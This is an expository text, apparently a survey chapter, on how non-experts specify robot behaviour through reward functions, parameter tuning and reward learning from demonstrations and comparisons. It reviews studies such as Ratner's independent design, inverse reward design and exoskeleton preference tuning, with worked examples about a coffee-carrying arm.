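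They also give a method for turning a goal into a reward, which would let people write the goal, the easier of the two, while the robot uses the reward. Every fact in the goal gets the same positive score for the exit action, and every other cell gets zero. Because later rewards count for less, the robot should make the facts true as quickly as it can and then exit.

The recipe can go wrong when a goal has several facts, because their scores add up and a partly finished job earns part of the reward. Suppose a robot should deliver a suitcase and end up at its dock, where it is already standing. If it exits now, one of the two facts is true and it earns one score. If the delivery and the trip back take seven steps and γ is 0.9, it earns two scores multiplied by 0.9⁷, or about 0.96 of one score. So the robot exits immediately without delivering the suitcase. Someone who notices the problem can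 fix it by raising γ to 0.99.

### Sliders, one room at a time

Rani and colleagues checked each table in a single starting situation, the one in the video. A table that works in one situation may fail in another, as the coffee example shows. Path C needs c above 0.5 and p above 0.6 in the first room, but c above 1.5 and p above 2.6 in the second. If both sliders run from 0 to 3, two thirds of all possible settings produce path C in the first room, but only about 7% in the second. A setting picked at random from those that work in the first room therefore has a one in ten chance of working in the second.

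In 2018, Ratner and colleagues had already tested a way to make this easier, using their slider task with participants from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. In the usual method, which they call *joint* design, the participant sees five environments at once and looks for one set of weights that works in all of them. In *independent* design, the participant sees one environment at a time and can choose different weights for each. Software then infers a common reward from the five sets of weights.

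Thirty people tried both methods on coloured grids, and 60 tried them with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. For the arm, participants used four sliders to weight closeness to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. After changing the weights, they could run a simulation to see the new movement.

Independent design took 51% less time on average and produced 70% less *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by acting on the reward the robot was given. Ratner and colleagues could calculate regret because they had chosen the true reward themselves. They showed participants only the behaviour it produced, and measured regret in environments the participants had not seen. Participants also found independent design easier. On the grids, they rated its speed and ease 5.5 on average, against 2.4 for joint design.

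In the grid study, everyone did independent design first, which probably put it at a disadvantage because participants had some practice by the time they reached joint design. A pilot of the arm study showed strong learning effects, so Ratner and colleagues varied the order in that study, and independent design still did better. They also checked whether the advantage came from the inference software instead of the division into rooms. Applying the same kind of software to the jointly designed weights lowered their regret, but regret remained higher than with independent design.

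The benefits were smaller in three further grid experiments with 80 people each, where independent design took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret on average. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five features, and made little difference when each contained all five or only two. It saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

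The method would help little in the two coffee rooms, because the laptop and the person matter in both. Any weights that work in the second room also work in the first, so a person doing joint design could tune for the second room alone. The method would be more useful if one room had only a laptop and another had only a person. The user could then choose c in one and p in the other without thinking about both at once.

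The follow-ups also found that people worked faster in environments where many different weights produced the right path, but their answers there led to more regret because those answers did little to narrow down the true reward. The first coffee room, for example, is quick to get right, but doing so rules out only a third of the slider settings.

These experiments measured how well people could turn a known path into weights. Participants did not have to choose the features or decide what they wanted, and Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that a real designer also has to come up with the desired behaviour.

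### A written reward as evidence

The software that combines the answers uses *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name. They treat a written reward as evidence about what the person wants rather than as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava, so the reward contains no penalty for it. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava. But even a huge lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behavior on grass and dirt, so the missing penalty is no evidence that the engineer thinks lava is safe. A robot that has information about where it was tested can take this into account.

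The method starts from an assumption about how people write rewards. A person is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that they truly value in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here w\* is the list of true weights, w̃ is the list the person wrote and M̃ is the environment they wrote it for. The trajectory ξ is what the robot does in M̃ when it follows w̃, so E[w\*·φ(ξ)] is the average true return of that behaviour. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total for all the rewards the person could have written gives a probability. β measures how good the person is at writing rewards. With β = 0 they write at random, and with a very large β they nearly always write a reward that produces the best possible behaviour.

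Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

The last factor is how probable the robot considered those weights beforehand.

Suppose the person at the table sets c = 0.6 and p = 0.7 in the first room, and the arm takes path C. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the person could have written only three rewards, one for each path. Assume also that β is 5 and that the arm starts with three equally likely sets of true weights. The true return is minus the cost from the coffee example.

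| True weights | True cost of A, B and C in the first room | Chance of writing a reward that produces C | Arm's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, p = 0.1 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 | 1% | 1% |
| c = 0.6, p = 0.7 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | 51% | 33% |
| c = 2, p = 3 | 5.0, 4.4, 2.0 | nearly 100% | 66% |

The arm now assigns a higher probability to the person having strong feelings about the laptop and their own space than to their having meant exactly what they wrote. Someone with true weights of 0.6 and 0.7 hardly cares which path the arm takes, and would often have written a reward for A or B by mistake. With a β of 50, which models a much more careful person, the last two rows would be almost equal.

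The arm's path in the second room depends on how it uses these beliefs. If it minimises the average cost, it takes B, which averages 3.6 against about 4.0 for A and C, and passes close to the person. Ratner and colleagues used this kind of average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prefer *risk-averse* planning, in which the robot picks the path whose worst case is least bad. The worst cases are 5.0 for A, 4.4 for B and 4.0 for C, so the arm takes C and keeps its distance from the person.

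This caution depends on what the arm compares each path with. If it instead measures how much worse each path is than the best one available under the same weights, the worst cases are 1.0 for A, 0.4 for B and 2.8 for C, and it takes B again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this need for a reference point and tried several. The behaviour the robot had shown in the training environment worked best in their tests, and in this example it leads to C.

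A second written reward gives stronger evidence. Suppose the person also sets the sliders for the second room and again makes the arm take C. Someone whose true weights were 0.6 and 0.7 would do this only about once in 21,000 times. If the arm multiplies the likelihoods from the two rooms, as the software for independent design does, c = 2 and p = 3 is almost certainly the best of the three candidates, and even the average-cost planner takes C.

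Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world with no human participants. The training maps had only dirt and grass around the target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design with risk-averse planning entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as one of the familiar terrains.

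The approach has limits for end users. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold in the paper's example, and if the user really did mean 0.6 and 0.7, the arm takes an unnecessary 4 m detour. The method also needs the true reward to be among the candidates. If nothing the arm can measure distinguishes a cat from a cushion, inference can't protect the cat. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses the worst-case idea, training policies against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

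### Inability, effort or a bad form

A larger experiment helps separate the reasons users rarely write rewards. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) worried that numbers would overwhelm people, so they replaced them with goals of high, medium or low priority, which software converted into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. They asked 409 people, about a third of whom had programming experience, to program a simulated household robot with drag-and-drop blocks. Each person used one of four interfaces for three tasks, such as bringing coffee to someone who could be in any room.

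People who only had to state goals wrote correct programs 60% of the time. This fell to 51% when they also had to list the states and actions the robot should consider, and about half of those who went wrong left out something necessary. People did better with step-by-step instructions, at 72%. If-then rules reached 68%, which was not significantly different from the goal-only interface. The goal-only programs were the shortest, averaging 2.8 blocks against 6.2 for step-by-step instructions, but took just as long to write.

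A third of the people who made mistakes with the goal-only interface entered a goal for every step of the job, as Rani and colleagues had also seen. Others made mistakes because the robot only knew about the room it was in, so the correct goal sometimes looked wrong to a person who could see the whole house. Ayalew and colleagues note that mistakes often left the robot standing still. They did not test an interface with numbers, so their results don't show whether hiding the numbers helped.

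Still, an inability to write reward functions does not seem to be non-experts' main obstacle in small tasks. Rates of 47% to 67% for score tables are not far from what people achieve with more familiar ways of programming a robot, although the tasks differ. Inability probably does matter when the robot can go round in loops or the list of relevant facts is long, but experts also make serious mistakes then.

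Effort is a more consistent deterrent. Rewards took longer to write than goals in all three of Rani and colleagues' writing studies. The extra minute matters little to someone who will live with a robot for years, but each reward covered only one situation. A user who has to return to the sliders whenever the furniture moves will soon prefer a setting that acts on the behaviour directly, such as a keep-out zone.

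The evidence most strongly supports changing the interface. In Rani and colleagues' studies, correct goals rose from 18% to 73% after people were shown when facts became false, a much bigger change than any they found from switching between goals and rewards. Dividing the work by room more than halved regret in Ratner and colleagues' main studies. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) goes further by not requiring users to set any weights. Users write traffic rules for a robot and then give feedback on its paths. The software keeps the largest weights consistent with their feedback, a cautious choice that would favour path C in the second coffee room.

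None of these forms helps a person work out what belongs in the reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a guided process for non-experts that starts with this problem. The person lists everything they want and asks why each item matters until, for example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". They then find something measurable for each remaining objective and answer comparison questions to set the weights. The paper contributes a workflow and algorithms, and the next step would be to test them on people like those in these studies. Explaining why the robot shouldn't go near the table might at least remind someone to account for the cat.

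## Setting a robot's parameters instead of its reward function

Other machines have controls like the coffee arm's laptop switch. A driver using adaptive cruise control chooses a speed and a gap to the car in front, but never sees how the car trades a smooth ride against a prompt one. Adjusting such controls is called *parameter tuning*. The effect is often easy to predict, but the robot learns nothing about why the person wanted the change.

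### What a setting changes

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, write a robot's navigation planner as a function:

a = G(x; θ)

Here x is the robot's situation, including its sensor readings and its goal. The action a might be a speed and a turning rate. The parameters θ on their small ground robot include the top speed, the margin the planner adds around obstacles and how densely it samples possible movements. When a person tunes the robot by changing θ, the planner uses the new values at its next step. If the person edits the reward weights w instead, the robot has to find the policy with the highest average return under the new weights.

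A robot with settings may still be optimising something. The coffee arm minimises its cost whether or not the laptop switch is on. The switch only rules out path A and doesn't change how the paths are ranked, whereas raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the ranking.

### Bans and weights in two rooms

Suppose the arm has a second switch that keeps it from passing close to the person. The weights stay at 0.1 whenever either switch is on.

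| Instruction | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on passing over the laptop | B, 1.4 m | B, 1.4 m |
| Both bans | C, 2.0 m | C, 4.0 m |
| No bans, c = 0.6 and p = 0.7 | C, 2.0 m | B, 1.4 m |

In the first room, the two bans together produce the same movement as the weights, so watching the arm wouldn't reveal which instruction it had. In the second room, the bans force the arm to take the 4 m detour, while the weights send it past the person. The person may want either the fixed behaviour that the bans set or the fixed trade-off that the weights set.

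The two also fail differently if a box blocks path C. An arm with both bans has no permitted path left and has to stop, while the weighted arm takes B. Stopping is sensible when the arm is carrying a scalding drink, but it is a nuisance if the cup is empty.

A very large weight acts almost like a ban, and with large enough values of c and p the arm keeps to path C even in the second room. But if C is blocked, the arm still takes the remaining path with the lowest total penalty, however high that penalty is, so a user who needs the arm to stop needs an actual ban.

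### Telling a setting from a weight

A control's name doesn't show whether it changes the robot's reward function. The ground robot's planner chooses each movement using a cost function that covers distance to obstacles, deviation from the route and progress towards the goal. Xiao and colleagues include the coefficients of that function among the parameters in θ, along with the top speed. Changing a coefficient reorders the robot's options just as changing c does, so it changes the reward even if the control is labelled a setting.

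A more reliable test is to change the circumstances and see what stays the same.

| Control | The detour becomes ten times longer | The furniture moves | The robot gets a different planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never pass over the laptop" | The arm takes the detour | The ban follows the laptop, if the arm can find it | The ban still applies |
| A no-go zone drawn on the table | The arm takes the detour | The zone may protect an empty spot | The zone still applies |
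| A weight of 0.6 m per second over the laptop | The arm crosses the laptop | The exchange rate stays, but the path may change | The weight applies if the planner minimises a cost |
| The number of movements the planner samples | No direct effect | An expert may have to retune it | The number may mean nothing |

The two bans at the top have the same effect until someone moves the laptop. The zone still covers the same 30 cm of table, though the person who drew it may think it protects the laptop.

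### When a policy learns its way around a setting

Low-level settings can lose their expected effect when the robot learns. In many robot arms, a controller pulls each joint towards a target angle, like a spring with a damper:

torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint speed

The constants K_p and K_d are the controller's *gains*. A high K_p makes the joint stiff, and a high K_d makes it resist fast movement. Engineers traditionally choose soft gains for tasks with a lot of contact and stiff gains for precise ones. This rule works when the arm follows a fixed list of targets, but Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) argue in *Tune to Learn* that it fails when a learned policy picks the targets in response to what happens.

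Researchers trained one policy on an arm with soft joints and rewarded it for holding a fixed pose while random forces pushed the arm. They trained another on an arm with stiff joints, with a more lenient reward for holding the pose and a penalty for abrupt changes of action. Then they pushed both arms and calculated each arm's stiffness by dividing the force by the distance the arm moved. The arm with soft joints was about five times stiffer than the other, even though its joint stiffness was 32 times lower.

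A policy can do this by exaggerating its targets. Suppose a push moves a joint by 0.01 radians. With a K_p of 320, the spring produces a torque of 3.2. With a K_p of 10, the policy can get the same torque by setting a target 0.32 radians away. So "make the arm gentler" belongs in the reward if the policy is going to be trained afterwards. Changing the stiffness after training would probably change how the arm feels, but the policy would still send targets suited to the old stiffness. A hard cap on torque is safer in this respect, because a policy can't get round it by exaggerating its targets.

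Gains affect how well a robot learns. Policies that imitated demonstrations succeeded more often with soft, heavily damped gains on all six simulated tasks. In block stacking, for example, they succeeded 85% of the time with these gains and 39% with others. Bronars and colleagues explain this with a model of a single joint. If the policy's targets contain random errors with variance σ², the resulting position errors have variance σ²K_p/(2K_d), so halving the stiffness K_p halves the variance. Policies that learned from rewards could succeed with soft or stiff gains if the experimenters retuned the rest of the training set-up. Stiff, heavily damped gains caused problems when policies moved from simulation to a real arm, mostly by making the arm oscillate.

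Human operators also adapted. Twelve people first adjusted how strongly a 3D mouse moved a real arm's target at each gain setting. They then used the mouse to steer the arm as it pushed a box to a goal, for a total of 1,297 trials. The gains varied at random, and the participants were not told which they had. With soft, heavily damped gains, they finished the task faster than with stiffer ones, and their success rates and ratings were about as good or better. The ratings therefore apply to a gain combined with a suitable mouse setting, and someone who could adjust only the gains might have found the same joints sluggish.

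### A slider for style

A better control for an end user might describe the whole movement and leave the joints to the software. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) gives the user a slider for *style*, meaning how a robot does a task rather than which task it does. People first mark which demonstrations of several tasks show an extreme style, such as the arm's straightest path past a person and its widest curve around them. One part of a neural network compresses each demonstration into a task and a style, and another part rebuilds the movement from the two. Training pushes the marked extremes to opposite ends of the style range. The user then picks a point in between, and the network produces a matching movement for every task it was trained on. The user doesn't have to set any weights, and nobody has to define features.

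A given slider setting has to produce the same style in every task. Fourteen people tested this with a real robot arm that handed them a plate, set down a cup and poured coffee. The slider controlled how far the arm stayed from their body. They could preview the first two tasks in simulation, but had to set the slider for pouring from experience. They needed fewer attempts with PECAN than with an older method whose slider was less consistent between tasks, and 11 of the 14 preferred PECAN.

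Nemlekar and colleagues also compared direct control with comparison queries. Ten people in a driving simulator tried to reach a target top speed and following distance. They either clicked points in a square, where each point was a driving style, or repeatedly chose between two clips, from which software inferred weights for speed and distance. Clicking took 6.1 attempts on average and choosing took 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another ten people first practised each method for ten minutes. They needed 2.1 attempts per target with the square and 3.9 with the comparisons, and nine of them preferred the square. One complained that the comparisons gave them "substantially less control".

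However, the task favoured the square because the experimenters chose the targets, so participants were searching for a known target. A passenger who doesn't know what following distance they like may find it easier to compare two clips, and some people in the earlier test said they liked to sit back and choose. Sliders labelled "speed" and "distance" might also have done well, since participants complained that the square's axes had no labels, but the experiment did not include any.

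A style slider is a setting, and it has the same weakness as the no-go zone. The arm's network used joint positions and velocities, so it had no information about a laptop. With the slider set to "far from the person", the arm would follow the same curve whether or not a laptop was underneath. The slider also covers only the tasks and styles in the network's training data. In the basic method, people have to mark 2ᵈ extremes for d aspects of style, which means four for the two aspects in the driving square and eight if a third is added.

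### Tuning by feel

Some settings have no name that a user would recognise. A hip exoskeleton has motors that help swing the wearer's thighs, and its settings include how strongly each motor pushes and when in the stride the push peaks. Few people could ask for a peak at 12% of the stride, but most can say which of two pushes feels better. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues used such choices, along with improvements the wearers suggested, to tune the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton. Early methods could handle only about two settings at a time unless an expert narrowed the search first. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the approach to more settings.

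Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, tuned six settings for eight healthy people on a treadmill. Each person made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance and 20 seconds with another. The software learned a reward from the answers:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₆f₆

This has the same form as the weighted sums in earlier sections, but f₁ to f₆ are the six settings themselves, such as the peak torque in newton metres. None of them measures a result of the assistance, such as comfort or effort. So although Ramella and colleagues call R a reward, learning it is much closer to parameter tuning. The weights would be useless on an exoskeleton with different settings, whereas a weight on the wearer's effort could be reused.

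A weighted sum of settings also can't express a preference for the middle of a range. The peak torque, for example, could vary from 5 to 8. A positive weight always makes 8 best and a negative weight makes 5 best, so no weight fits a person who prefers 6.5. The software reduced this problem by choosing from 40 random patterns, few of which would have had several settings at their limits. Even so, all eight people ended up near the earliest permitted peak for one of the pushes. They may have liked an early push, but a weighted sum would move the setting towards that limit even if they preferred a slightly later peak.

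In a second round, participants compared their preferred pattern with altered versions. Most kept choosing the original, but four of the eight did not when the alteration changed how quickly the push built up. That setting may matter less to people. The patterns they chose also wasted less power pushing against the leg's movement, which suggests that the choices had a physical basis.

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with the middle of the range by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can peak anywhere. After each comparison, the software looks for new settings mainly where the model predicts that the wearer will like them. It tuned six settings in 20 rounds, with a validation accuracy of 90.7%. The earlier preference-based systems in the paper's comparison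 tuned at most four, and one of them took 50 rounds. With the tuned settings, people used about 15% less energy than when walking unassisted, but that figure combines the benefits of personal settings and of having a motor at all.

The person choosing between walks doesn't have to be the one wearing the robot. *POLAR* (2022) describes tuning the software that generates walking movements for a two-legged robot and a powered prosthesis. Engineers normally adjust the software's parameters by hand, guessing how each will affect the real machine. Here, a person instead judged which of two walks was better. The parameters set constraints on an optimiser, which then worked out the gait, much as the coffee arm works out a path that obeys its bans.

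### Planner settings from driving and praise

Wheeled robots pose a similar problem, because their planners have settings that only a specialist understands. According to Xiao and colleagues, experts typically have to retune these settings by trial and error for each new place, and one set of values may not suit all of a complicated building. But most people can steer a robot by remote control, so one of the group's methods works out the settings from a drive steered by a person.

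The software splits the recording wherever the way of driving changes. For each stretch, it searches for the θ that makes the planner's actions G(x; θ) as close as possible to the person's actions in the same situations. In the experiments, this took about eight hours on a laptop. A classifier then learns to recognise each kind of place, so the robot can load the right settings when it gets there. Two other methods take less of the person's time. One learns from moments when the person takes over, and *APPLE* (2021) needs only feedback such as "good job" or "bad job".

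Imitating a person's driving captures what they did but not why. Suppose someone slows down in a narrow corridor because a patient is asleep nearby. The software may set a low top speed for all narrow corridors, and the robot will drive slowly even where nobody is asleep. A reward with a feature for noise near sleeping people could prevent this, but somebody would have to think of the feature and give the robot a way to measure it.

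*APPLE* is partly a reward method because it uses the person's approval as a stand-in for the reward and picks the settings with the highest predicted approval. This improved navigation with both simulated and real feedback, including in 50 simulated environments and one physical environment that the robot had not seen before. The physical experiments used frequent feedback to shorten training, and a large study with people of different skill levels was still to come. Both approaches keep the original planner, including its obstacle avoidance, so a badly chosen setting is less dangerous than a badly learned policy might be.

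### Searching among thousands of behaviours

Gestures and sounds offer too many options for a menu. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small home robot helping them find lost objects, such as a signal to show that it was searching. Participants could combine any of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, which makes more than nine billion possible signals. They could browse and search the collection or answer questions that each offered three options.

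The software also recorded which behaviours people tried out and which they ignored while they browsed, and used this data to learn features that placed behaviours from the same group close together. With 42 different people, these features captured preferences in fewer questions than features learned from the behaviours alone. People who are only picking settings can therefore help supply the features for a later reward function.

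In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) combine a search over behaviours with reward learning. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, builds on two older ones. The first, CMA-ES, samples behaviours from a distribution, asks the user to rank them and shifts the distribution towards the favourites. The behaviours improve over time, but those drawn from the same part of the distribution can look so alike that people struggle to rank them. The second method learns reward weights and asks about behaviours that its current estimate scores equally, because the answers are informative. These behaviours are easier to tell apart, but the user doesn't see them improve, because those that tie are mediocre even when the estimate is nearly right.

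CMA-ES-IG draws many behaviours from its search distribution, sorts them into groups and shows the user the centre of each group. The options therefore differ from one another and still improve from round to round. It also updates a reward estimate, so the user can ask to see the behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to show emotions through gestures, ranking three movements at a time. Afterwards they rated each method from 0 to 8 and ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

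| Method | Robot adapted to me | Easy to use | Average rank points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Most informative questions | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

The method people liked least, asking the most informative questions, was probably not the least accurate. In simulations, it recovered preferences better than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features and worse with 16 or 32. The real tasks used four and six. In simulated robot tasks with four features, the methods differed little in accuracy. Dennler, Shi and colleagues could not measure accuracy with real people, whose true preferences were unknown, so the experiment shows which method people enjoyed but not which produced the best handovers. The participants were also university students aged 19 to 32, and people with limited mobility, who might depend on such an arm, may judge the methods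 differently.

### Finding out what a rule is worth

Users may not mean their rules as strictly as the robot applies them. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* tested this with 31 people and a simulated transport robot in a factory. Participants drew roads, zones to avoid and speed-limit zones on a map. The robot initially followed every rule wherever it could. Participants were then asked up to 20 times to choose the better of two routes for the same job, and were shown how long each route took and which rules it broke.

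Behind the map, each rule has a hidden weight in units of time:

cost of a route = travel time + the sum of (weight of each rule × number of stretches that break it)

Driving along a road earns the robot a bonus. Suppose a shortcut crosses one stretch of an avoid zone and takes 60 seconds, while the permitted route takes 100. A person who picks the shortcut shows that avoiding the zone is worth at most 40 seconds to them. The software keeps the highest weight consistent with that choice, here 40, so the robot will still make a 30-second detour to respect the zone, but not a 50-second one.

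The same procedure would work for the coffee arm. Suppose the person has set both bans, sees paths B and C in the second room, and picks B. Then 1.4 + p is at most 4.0, so p is at most 2.6. This one choice turns one of the bans into a trade-off without asking the person for a number. With p just under 2.6 and the laptop ban still in force, the arm takes C in the first room and B in the second. The weights c = 0.6 and p = 0.7 give the same two results, but the revised ban is more cautious. In a third room where C is 3.0 m long, the arm with the revised ban would still keep its distance, while the arm with p = 0.7 would pass close by.

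In the factory study, 30 of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that broke their own rules, and they chose the alternative in 44% of the questions. The robot's jobs took 81% longer on average under the initial rules than with no rules, and 55% longer after the questions. People who had written more rules tended to accept more exceptions, but this link did not appear among the ten who had used the system before.

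The time saved is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software started with every rule at its maximum weight and picked questions with large potential time savings. Answers were therefore almost certain to speed the robot up on average. Participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour also barely changed, staying between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10. The 44% is more convincing, because people were free to insist on their rules and often didn't. But most participants were from a university engineering faculty, and none had to share a real factory floor with the robot. Workers the robot might hit could well keep more of their avoid zones.

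Some participants also found the choices too coarse. Almost half wanted to edit their rules during the questions. Others were frustrated when both routes were bad. Others rejected a route because it broke an important rule along with a trivial one, and the software could not tell the two apart. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain.

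## Learning a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

The person at the table may not know how many extra metres the arm should travel to avoid a second near their shoulder, but they can tell at once that they prefer path C to path B. They could probably also take the arm by the wrist and lead it along C. In *reward learning*, the person demonstrates, chooses or corrects movements, and software looks for a reward function that would explain what they did.

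People who tune a style slider or an exoskeleton make similar judgements, but their answers set only that device. A reward can carry over to situations the person never saw, because "0.7 m per second close to me" means the same thing in every room. Any mistakes in the reward carry over too. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that if the software models people wrongly, the robot may learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

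### A model of how people choose

Four of the 31 people in the factory study gave answers that no set of weights could explain. Software that takes every answer as a hard fact can't learn anything consistent from such a person, so most methods assume that people usually choose well and sometimes slip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat almost anything a person does to a robot as a choice from a set of options, with better options more likely:

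P(option | w) = exp(β · R(option)) / Σ exp(β · R(each option))

R is the return, under the weights w, of the trajectory that an option represents. Inverse reward design uses the same formula with written rewards as the options, and β again measures how good the person is at choosing. When β is very large, each choice becomes a hard constraint on the weights, such as 1.4 + p ≥ 2.0 when someone picks C over B.

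If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, this formula gives the probabilities that add no further assumption. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. The value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the reward is fixed, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. The coffee example fixes the scale by setting the weight on length to −1.

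To use the formula, the software needs to know what the person could have done and which movement each option stands for.

| What the person does | Options | Movement that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Every path they could have shown | That path |
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The movement in that clip |
| Pushes the arm as it moves | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
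| Switches the arm off | Press the button, or leave it alone | The path so far and then standing still, or the whole planned path |

### What two answers tell the coffee arm

Suppose the arm considers three pairs of weights equally likely: c and p both 0.1, which makes A the best path in the first room; c = 0.6 and p = 0.1, which makes B the best; and c = 0.6 and p = 0.7, which makes C the best. The person watches A and C and picks C. Then they watch B and C and pick C again. With only two options, the formula becomes

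P(C rather than A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of A − cost of C)))

The arm updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule after each answer. The chances in this table assume β = 5.

| True weights | Cost of A, B and C | Chance of picking C over A | Chance of picking C over B | Belief after both answers, β = 5 | Belief after both answers, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, p = 0.1 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 | 2% | 8% | 0.00 | 0.19 |
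| c = 0.6, p = 0.1 | 2.2, 1.5, 2.0 | 73% | 8% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| c = 0.6, p = 0.7 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | 73% | 62% | 0.89 | 0.47 |

For the bottom row, 0.731 × 0.622 = 0.455. The products for all three rows add up to 0.512, and 0.455/0.512 = 0.89. Picking C over A nearly rules out the low value of c, but it leaves the other two candidates equally likely because they have the same value for the laptop. Only the answer about B gives any information about the person's own space.

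The value of β affects which path the arm takes next. With β = 5, path C has the lowest average cost, at 2.00 against 2.03 for B. With β = 1, B's average falls to 1.78 while C's stays at 2.00, so the arm takes B immediately after the person has rejected it. A lower β treats answers as less reliable, so the arm needs more of them before it changes its path. With a high β, the arm can act on a single mistaken answer. Someone whose true weights are 0.6 and 0.1 has an 8% chance of picking C over B by mistake, after which the arm assigns 89% probability to the wrong weights.

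### Demonstrations

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The person guides the robot's arm by hand, steers it with a joystick or keyboard, or moves a virtual arm. The software then estimates which reward weights would make that path a good choice among all the paths the person could have shown.

If the person demonstrates path C, the beliefs with β = 5 become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.85, almost as clear a result as the two comparisons gave. With a single demonstration, the person rejects both A and B. Path C has a cost of 2.0 under all three sets of weights, so the arm learns only from the costs of the rejected paths.

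The formula's denominator adds up those alternatives, but a real arm has too many to add, so researchers approximate the sum or sample from it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula for demonstrations that leaves the denominator out, which makes the calculation easy, but the arm in the coffee example would learn nothing this way.

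The software can also be wrong about which alternatives the person had. Suppose the person demonstrates B because they can't reach far enough to lead the arm along C. When B is compared only with A, the demonstration supports the weights 0.6 and 0.7 with a probability of 0.35. If the software assumes that C was also available, the probability falls to 0.22, and the software underestimates how much the person cares about their own space.

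Many people lack the skill to demonstrate a task well, especially on a robot arm with many joints. People also don't always want a robot to behave as they would. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. Demonstrations suit tasks that the person can easily perform on the robot, and they are most useful at the start, when the robot has almost no information.

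### Comparisons, and how a robot picks the next one

In a comparison query, the person watches two movements and says which is better. They don't have to control the robot, and they judge its behaviour instead of their own. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so six answers can tell apart at most 2⁶ = 64 reward functions. If the robot asks poor questions, people have to answer many more of them.

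An older method, *volume removal*, chooses questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the best question by this standard shows the person the same movement twice. The person can only guess, so the answer is completely unpredictable but useless. In practice, the method tends to choose questions that are nearly as bad, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

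Their alternative maximises the *expected information*:

information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. Asking the person to compare two identical movements has a value of 1 − 1 = 0.

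At the start of the coffee example, with β = 5, asking about A and C is worth 0.40 bits, compared with 0.36 for A and B and 0.25 for B and C, so the arm asks about A and C. Once the person has picked C, repeating that question would add 0.02 bits, while asking about B and C is now worth 0.26. These are the two questions in the example above, in the same order.

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, which could represent the time it takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop when even the best question is expected to add less information than its penalty. On average, earlier answers only reduce the information a later question can add. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the coffee arm stops after two questions, since the best third question would add about 0.10 bits.

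In tests of the two methods, 15 people taught simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 people taught a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, in plain language, so the preferences were their own. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order. People found the high-information questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said the behaviour learned from those questions matched their preferences better.

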